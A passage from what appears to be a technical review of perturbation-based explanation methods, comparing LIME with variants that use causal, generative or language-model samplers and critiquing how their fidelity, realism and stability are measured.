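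ExIFFI does not sample around the input, so LIME's kind of sampling cannot be the cause. The gap between training and use may not be the cause either, because Ozechi also trained a forest on the last period alone, and its explanations had their smallest effect in that period and their largest in the first, which was not in its training data. Something about the later transactions seems to lower the measure for every model. The forests' scores may depend on more features there, so that replacing five of them has less effect.

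Ozechi applied the original forest's explanations to forests retrained on newer data. The old explanations had between 72 and 77 per cent of the effect of fresh ones, and this share did not fall steadily over time. They were still far better than a random choice of features, but an organisation that updates its model should produce new explanations.

The fraud and survey studies come closest to real use, but both replay recorded data through models that the researchers built for the experiments. Neither shows what happened to users of a deployed system when its data changed.

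None of these experiments varies LIME's sampling while the data change, so they cannot separate the harm done by off-manifold samples from the effects of a model that is wrong on new data, or of a surrogate applied too far from where LIME fitted it. Burger varied the samples for a fixed model, but tested the surrogates on records from the same population. In that test, breaking the links between features did no harm at the explained person, where the surrogate's average error was 0.034 with shuffled records and 0.043 with whole ones. Repeating this comparison on records collected after a correlation has weakened would show whether realistic samples make LIME's explanations more reliable under covariate shift or, as in the pension example, less reliable.

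## Experiments that replace LIME's sampling

If unrealistic perturbations spoil LIME's explanations, more realistic ones should improve them. Several research groups have tested this by keeping LIME's linear fit and replacing its sampler. Most of the new samplers do produce inputs that look more like real data. It is harder to show that the explanations are better, because many scores in these studies would improve with the new samples even if the explanations were no more accurate.

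### Causal samples for tables

Cinquini and Guidotti designed CALIME to prevent perturbations such as the 24-year-old with a doctorate. It works in five steps:

1. An algorithm called NCDA searches the reference data for a causal graph. It models each feature as a function of its direct causes plus noise.
2. For each root feature, meaning one with no causes in the graph, CALIME fits a probability distribution. For every other feature, it trains a regression that predicts the feature from its direct causes.
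3. To create a perturbation, CALIME picks some root features at random and draws new values for them.
4. It uses the regressions to recompute every feature that depends on a changed one.
5. It fits a weighted surrogate to the black-box model's outputs as LIME does, here with the lasso.

If the graph for the bank's data has an arrow from age to education, a copy that stays 24 also keeps its high-school education. If its age changes, its education changes too. In one of Cinquini and Guidotti's examples, a 34-year-old with education level 6.5 becomes a 32-year-old with a doctorate (level 8). The copy is younger but better educated because the regression predicts education from the new age alone and ignores how this customer differed from others of the same age. Karimi's three-step counterfactual would preserve that difference.

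Cinquini and Guidotti compared CALIME with LIME and two other variants on five public datasets, which cover banknotes, patches of outdoor photographs, simulated telescope signals, breast tumours and red wines. The datasets have 569 to 19,020 records and 4 to 30 features. They trained a random forest and a neural network on each dataset and explained at least 100 records from it. Of the two other variants, F-LIME draws its samples from a generative network, and D-LIME uses a cluster of real records around the explained one. In the table, the first number is fidelity (R²) and the second is the average distance from a sample to the nearest real record.

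| Dataset | LIME | CALIME | F-LIME | D-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes | 0.66 / 0.19 | 0.66 / 0.09 | 0.64 / 0.11 | 0.61 / 0.19 |
| Red wines | 0.49 / 0.23 | 0.68 / 0.09 | 0.63 / 0.21 | 0.61 / 0.21 |
| Outdoor photographs | 0.40 / 0.61 | 0.45 / 0.49 | 0.45 / 0.55 | 0.41 / 0.61 |
| Breast tumours | 0.65 / 0.34 | 0.73 / 0.30 | 0.72 / 0.34 | 0.71 / 0.39 |

CALIME did best on both measures, though its lead in fidelity over the next method was large only on the wine dataset. On two other measures of realism, F-LIME, which does not use a causal graph, beat CALIME on three of the four datasets.

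The results for D-LIME cast doubt on the distance measure. D-LIME's samples are real records, yet on three of the four datasets they were slightly further from the reference records than LIME's random samples were. On the banknote dataset, an outlier score combining three detectors was 672 for D-LIME, 459 for LIME and 236 for CALIME. If real records score as less plausible than random ones, these measures must depend on something besides realism, probably on how compact a neighbourhood is.

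To measure stability, Cinquini and Guidotti compared each record's explanation with those of the five most similar records. LIME was at least as stable as CALIME when explanations used up to four features, and CALIME was more stable when they used more. For the neural network on the tumour data, LIME had slightly higher fidelity (0.44 against 0.41) when the explanation used all 30 features.

CALIME did less well when Khadka and colleagues used it as a baseline for their own method, on six datasets with three types of neural network each. Its average R² was 0.61, compared with 0.50 for LIME, but it beat LIME in only nine of the 18 combinations and lost in eight. It lost with every network on the credit-default and census data. Khadka and colleagues also added a little noise to each input and compared the five most important features before and after. The overlap was 0.44 for CALIME and 0.88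 for LIME, and CALIME's was lower in all 18 cases. CALIME took more than 50 seconds per explanation and LIME about a fifth of a second or less, although a user could find the causal graph once and reuse it. CALIME did well on the mushroom data, which consist entirely of categories, so its losses are not explained by the fact that it is meant for continuous features and several of the datasets consist of categories coded as numbers.

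NCDA also relies on strong assumptions: no hidden variable influences several features, the data are not a biased selection, and features do not influence each other in a loop. The banknote data probably violate the first, because all the features of a note are measured from one digital image, which makes the note a common cause of them all. The graph that NCDA found has arrows from entropy to variance and from variance to curtosis, and Cinquini and Guidotti argue that CALIME's higher attributions for variance and curtosis reflect how banknotes really work. If the graph is wrong, it may still reproduce the correlations well enough to yield realistic samples, but there is then no basis for reading CALIME's explanations as causal.

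### Generated portraits

For images, LIME hides segments at random. Hair covers many segments of a portrait, so LIME will rarely hide all of it and leave the face visible. *POMELO* (Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2026) instead uses a generator to change the whole picture, so parts that normally change together also change together in the samples.

The POMELO experiments use two kinds of generator, a normalising flow and a diffusion model. A normalising flow is a network that converts an image into a list of random-looking numbers and can convert the list back without loss. POMELO blends the portrait's list with a random one, on average in equal parts, and converts the result back into a face. A diffusion model creates images by removing noise step by step. With this generator, POMELO adds noise to the portrait in a reversible way and then removes it with some randomness, which produces a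 slightly different face.

Since every segment changes to some degree, LIME's yes-or-no features no longer work. POMELO instead gives each segment a number between 0 and 1, which is 1 if its pixels stay the same and falls as they change more. It then fits a linear surrogate with these numbers as its features.

The black-box model was a neural network that classified celebrity portraits as bald or as one of four hair colours, with 91 per cent accuracy. Ademi and colleagues explained 5,000 of its predictions, using 800 perturbations for each. They measured the realism of the perturbed images by their distance from the training portraits in a neural network's feature space.

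| Images | Distance from training portraits |
|---|---|
| POMELO, normalising flow | 398 |
| Real portraits not used in training | 413 |
| POMELO, diffusion model | 415 |
| LIME, segments filled with their average colour | 423 |
| LIME, segments blurred | 496 |
| LIME, segments filled with grey | 611 |
| Unrelated small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 640 |
| LIME, segments filled with black | 717 |
| Random noise | 1,388 |

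Filling segments with black moved portraits further from the training data than unrelated photographs were, and biased the classifier towards "black hair". But filling segments with their average colour, the software's default, scored within ten points of real portraits. On this measure, POMELO mainly fixes a problem with grey and black fillings, though Lindl and colleagues found a clearer gap for the default on ordinary photographs. The flow's images were closer to the training data than real portraits were, which may mean they were blander than real faces.

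POMELO's explanations, especially those made with the flow, overlapped more with human-made masks of the relevant region than LIME's did. But LIME's default explanations were about ten times as stable when repeated. A thousand samples took about 2 seconds with LIME, 5 with the flow and 35 with the diffusion model.

### Sentences completed by a language model

LIME-LLM, released by Mihaila and colleagues in January 2026, applies the idea to text. Like LIME, it randomly selects which words to keep. A language model then replaces the others, so "the food was not good" might become "the food was really good". LIME-LLM prompts the model to preserve the classifier's label in half of the 20 variants of each text and to push the text towards a different label in the other half. It then fits a linear surrogate whose only inputs are which words were kept, and weights each variant by its word overlap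 with the original text and its similarity in meaning.

The model writes one text for each selection. Because the selection comes before the text, the features in the regression vary separately, which free paraphrases like LLiMe's do not ensure.

The scores in the table again measure agreement with the words that annotators marked. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. BERT, an older language model adapted to each task, had classified all 150 texts correctly. Integrated Gradients, the only method in the table that uses the classifier's internals, served as a reference.

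| Method | Sentiment | Hate speech | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| SHAP | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| LLiMe (free paraphrases) | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

LIME-LLM ranked first on all three tasks. On a second score, which is more sensitive to falsely highlighted words, Integrated Gradients beat it narrowly on hate speech and by a wider margin on sentiment.

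LIME's scores are suspiciously low. Mihaila and colleagues attribute its grammar score of 0.26 to broken sentences that provide no signal, but an explanation with no signal would score about 0.5. LIME must have consistently ranked the marked words low. Reversing its ranking would raise the grammar score to about 0.74, well above LIME-LLM's, and the hate speech score to 0.66, also above LIME-LLM's. LIME may have explained the wrong class. If it explained the class "acceptable", a word that makes a sentence unacceptable would get a negative attribution. The same mistake in the sentiment task, where half the texts were positive and half negative, would produce a score near 0.5, which is what LIME got. Until someone rules out this conjecture, the gap between LIME and LIME-LLM is weak evidence about sampling. The gap between LIME-LLM and SHAP, which also deletes words, is smaller.

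### Penalising or excluding unrealistic copies

An approach that takes less computation keeps LIME's samples but reduces the influence of those that look unlike real data. In *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021) train a separate network to score each altered image's realism from 0 (a fully grey picture) to 1 (the original). They multiply the model's output by this score before fitting the surrogate.

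Multiplying the model's output by the realism score is risky because it treats an unrealistic image as if the model had given it a low probability. Suppose a model ignores the picture and always outputs 0.8. The picture has two segments, and the realism score is 1 with both visible, 0.5 with one and 0 with neither. The adjusted outputs are 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0, so a regression with equal sample weights gives each segment an attribution of 0.4, even though the model uses neither. If the score were used as the sample weight instead, both attributions would be zero. Ademi and colleagues describe the method as weighting the samples, which would be the safer design, but in the 2021 paper's description, the LIME variant multiplies the outputs.

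Qiu and colleagues also tested the score with RISE, a relative of LIME that averages random masks weighted by the model's outputs. Their test deletes the most important pixels first and measures how fast the prediction falls. The correction improved the result by 1 to 3 per cent on ImageNet but worsened it by 13 to 29 per cent on a smaller photo collection. When the researchers multiplied the test's outputs by the same realism score, the correction helped on both collections, by 5 to 31 per cent. This second test provides little independent support because it uses the same adjustment as the method it evaluates. In a user study, 39 people clearly preferred the corrected explanations, but the ten images were chosen from those where the two versions visibly differed. *Generating Perturbation-based Explanations with Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022), a later version of the work,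 reports better results "in most cases".

A user who knows which combinations are impossible can also rule them out directly. *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models*, by Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues, presents CLIME, which samples only inputs that satisfy logical rules. For a real bank's marketing data, the rules required, for example, that students be unmarried and under 35, and that three columns about earlier contact with a client agree on whether there had been any. For one client, all three columns were among the five most important features without the rules, but only one was with them. The impossible combinations therefore affected the explanation, but Shrotri and colleagues note that a user cannot tell from the two feature lists which is better.

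### Random samples with a different fit

Some of LIME's problems may come from the regression rather than the samples. In *Locally Invariant Explanations* (NeurIPS 2023), Dhurandhar, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues kept random perturbations but looked for coefficients that hold across more than one set of them. Their method, LINEX, draws two samples from the same neighbourhood, assigns a surrogate to each, and uses the sum of the two surrogates as the explanation. It updates the surrogates in turn, choosing each one's coefficients so that the sum fits that surrogate's sample as well as possible, with every coefficient limited to between $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$.

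Suppose the best coefficient for income is 0.5 in the first sample and 0.3 in the second, and $\gamma$ is 1. The first surrogate's coefficient rises while the sum is below 0.5, and the second's falls while the sum is above 0.3. The first stops at its limit of 1 and the second settles at −0.7, so the sum is 0.3. If the best coefficients were 0.5 and −0.2, the surrogates would end at 1 and −1, and income would get a coefficient of zero. Dhurandhar and colleagues prove that, for independent features, LINEX returns the smaller coefficient if the signs agree and zero if they conflict.

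On the iris dataset, a standard collection of flower measurements, LIME's coefficients for a flower and its nearest neighbours differed by 0.32 on average. With LINEX and random samples, the difference was 0.04. It was 0.22 for MeLIME, which generates realistic neighbours, and 0.26 for MAPLE, which selects real ones. A different fit therefore improved stability more than realistic samples did. (LINEX with realistic samples was better still, at 0.02.)

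Surrogates fitted to realistic neighbours were more accurate. The next table gives the surrogate's average error at the explained input. The last column shows results for MAPLE on the medical data and MeLIME on the other datasets.

| Dataset | LIME | LINEX, random samples | Realistic neighbours, ordinary fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 0.015 | 0.013 | 0.008 |
| Medical spending | 0.158 | 0.130 | 0.063 |
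| Clothing images | 0.162 | 0.149 | 0.001 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.191 | 0.186 | 0.100 |
| Film reviews | 0.079 | 0.069 | 0.029 |

Stability is also easy to achieve by shrinking coefficients, and an explanation that gave every feature a coefficient of zero would be perfectly stable. More importantly, LINEX cannot detect off-manifold artefacts, because it removes only what its two samples disagree on. Both samples come from the same neighbourhood and contain the same kinds of impossible customer. If a model uses salary and ignores the pension, both samples attribute the decision to salary, so LINEX keeps that attribution.

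### Scores that favour the new samples

CALIME's fidelity scores, in both tests, come from CALIME's own samples, and LIME's come from LIME's. This favours whichever samples vary less. Take a model $f(x) = x + x^2$, an explained input at 0 and samples from a normal distribution around it with standard deviation $h$. The best linear surrogate has a slope of 1 whatever the value of $h$, but its fidelity is

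$$R^2 = \frac{h^2}{h^2 + 2h^4} = \frac{1}{1 + 2h^2},$$

which is 0.33 for $h = 1$, 0.67 for $h = 0.5$ and 0.89 for $h = 0.25$. The attribution is the same each time, and every sample is a plausible input. Cinquini and Guidotti report that CALIME's neighbourhoods are closer to the explained record and denser than LIME's, so its higher R² may come partly from easier samples.

A fair comparison requires scoring every surrogate on the same inputs, as Burger did with census records. Sampling whole neighbouring records beat LIME's own sampler in all ten random splits of the data, so the new samplers' advantage may be real. But neighbouring records with their feature values shuffled did almost as well, which suggests that most of the gain came from sampling nearby and little from preserving the links between features. None of the CALIME experiments includes this control. A future experiment could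 add it by running LIME with independent draws in a neighbourhood as narrow as CALIME's and scoring both methods on the same real records.

Deletion tests have a similar bias. Ademi and colleagues showed this by repeating the test with five ways of filling the deleted pixels: black, grey, average colour, blur and generated content. Explanations did best when the test filled the pixels the same way the sampler did. The researchers therefore drew no firm conclusions from the test about which explanations were most faithful.

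Agreement with people avoids this circularity, but it only shows that an explanation matches what people expect. If the hair-colour classifier partly relied on dark eyebrows, a correct explanation would highlight them and score lower as a result. Ademi and colleagues acknowledge that overlap with human masks doesn't show how the model decides. Dhurandhar and colleagues report that fraud experts at a financial institution found LINEX's attributions sensible for 913 of 1,000 invoices. Those experts knew what indicates fraud, but they didn't necessarily know what the model used.

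The problem is more serious for LIME-LLM because the language model may itself introduce human judgements about which words matter. The method preferentially replaces words presumed to be important, such as strong sentiment words, and half of the prompts ask for replacements that change the label. Mihaila and colleagues also tuned the prompts on development texts with marked words. When the language model replaces "terrible" with its opposite, "great", the classifier's output will change and the surrogate will rank "terrible" first, as an annotator would. That ranking is correct for the classifier, but the procedure could miss a shortcut that no human reader would suspect. A better test would be to train a classifier to respond to a meaningless word and check whether LIME-LLM finds it.

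### Errors that a generator adds

In-painting fills a hidden part of a picture with generated content, and it can succeed where simple fillings fail. Lindl and colleagues tried eight ways to colour the hidden segments in one photograph of an adhesive bandage. None made LIME rank the bandage first, but their generative method, LILI, did.

But an in-painter can also put back what it should remove. In another photograph, the hidden segments covered three rose hips but left traces at their edges, and the in-painter used these traces to draw the rose hips again. The classifier stayed confident, so a surrogate would wrongly show the fruit as unimportant. The sample would still get a high realism score because it looks entirely realistic. Lindl and colleagues reduced the problem by hiding a few extra pixels around each segment. Expanding the masks by 3 pixels gave the best explanations on their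 score, while expanding them by 8 pixels gave worse results than no expansion, perhaps because the larger masks covered parts of neighbouring segments.

The language model that writes the variants can affect an explanation as much as the choice of explanation method. Mihaila and colleagues tested LIME-LLM with different language models on the same classifiers. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-4.1 lowered the sentiment score from 0.68 to 0.58 and the hate-speech score from 0.63 to 0.55. Replacing it with Gemini 3 Flash raised the hate-speech score to 0.66 but lowered the grammar score to 0.54, the same as SHAP's.

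Learned samplers are also least reliable under covariate shift. POMELO's generators need the black-box model's training data or similar data. Ademi and colleagues warn that if the explained image lies outside the distribution of that data, the perturbed versions may too, and they leave this case to future work. CALIME's regressions, trained on the bank's earlier customers, would have to extrapolate to predict the education of an applicant younger than any of them.

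### Effects that realistic samples cannot separate

Even a perfect generator cannot show which of two features a model uses if one is a function of the other. Suppose that $x_2 = x_1^2$ for every real record. One model computes $x_1^2$ and ignores the second feature, while another returns $x_2$. Their outputs are identical on every realistic input, so any explainer restricted to such inputs must give both the same explanation. A linear surrogate with coefficients of 0 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$ fits both models with an R² of 1, but for the first model it assigns the whole effect to a feature that the model ignores.

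In real data the link is usually close rather than exact, and the regression then depends on its penalty. Take a model that returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation in the samples is $\rho$. A ridge surrogate minimises the mean squared error plus $\lambda(\beta_1^2 + \beta_2^2)$, which gives

$$\beta_1 = \frac{1 + \lambda - \rho^2}{(1+\lambda)^2 - \rho^2}, \qquad \beta_2 = \frac{\lambda\rho}{(1+\lambda)^2 - \rho^2}.$$

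With a small penalty of $\lambda = 0.01$, the coefficients are as follows.

| Correlation in the samples | Feature the model uses | Feature the model ignores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.99 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 0.998 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Correlation does little harm until features nearly duplicate each other, as the radius and perimeter of breast tumours do, with a correlation of about 0.998. With a penalty ten times smaller, the ignored feature's coefficient would fall to 0.17 in that row, but would stay at half when the correlation is exactly 1.

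Correlation also increases random error. For a given amount of noise around the linear fit, the variance of each coefficient is proportional to $1/(1-\rho^2)$, so features with a correlation of 0.998 need about 250 times as many samples as independent features for the same precision. This may help explain why CALIME's five most important features changed so easily in the test by Khadka and colleagues. The lasso tends to keep one of several nearly identical features, and a little noise can change which one it keeps.

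CALIME makes education depend more strongly on age than it does in the data. Real customers of the same age differ in education, but CALIME recomputes education only when one of its causes changes. It never varies education at a fixed age, even between levels that are common at that age. If the bank's model responds to education alone, CALIME can detect this only through changes in age. Sampling education from its distribution at each age would recover some of the lost information without creating implausible customers.

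Ademi and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for POMELO. If every blond celebrity had blue eyes, the generator would change hair and eyes together, and the explanation would highlight both even if the classifier used only hair. They consider this useful for finding spurious correlations and describe POMELO as explaining the model and the data distribution together. A developer could learn from such an explanation that hair and eye color are linked in the data, but not whether the classifier uses eye color.

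Text suffers less from this problem because almost any word can appear in a fluent sentence without the words that usually accompany it. LIME-LLM can replace either "not" or "good" while keeping the other, and the sentence will still read naturally. The bank's salary and pension columns can't be changed separately while keeping the data realistic. For the same reason, ManifoldShap gives half the credit to a pension column that the model ignores. ROPE avoids the problem only by querying points that may lie off the manifold. Finding out which of the two columns the model uses requires querying the model on a customer with a salary and no pension.
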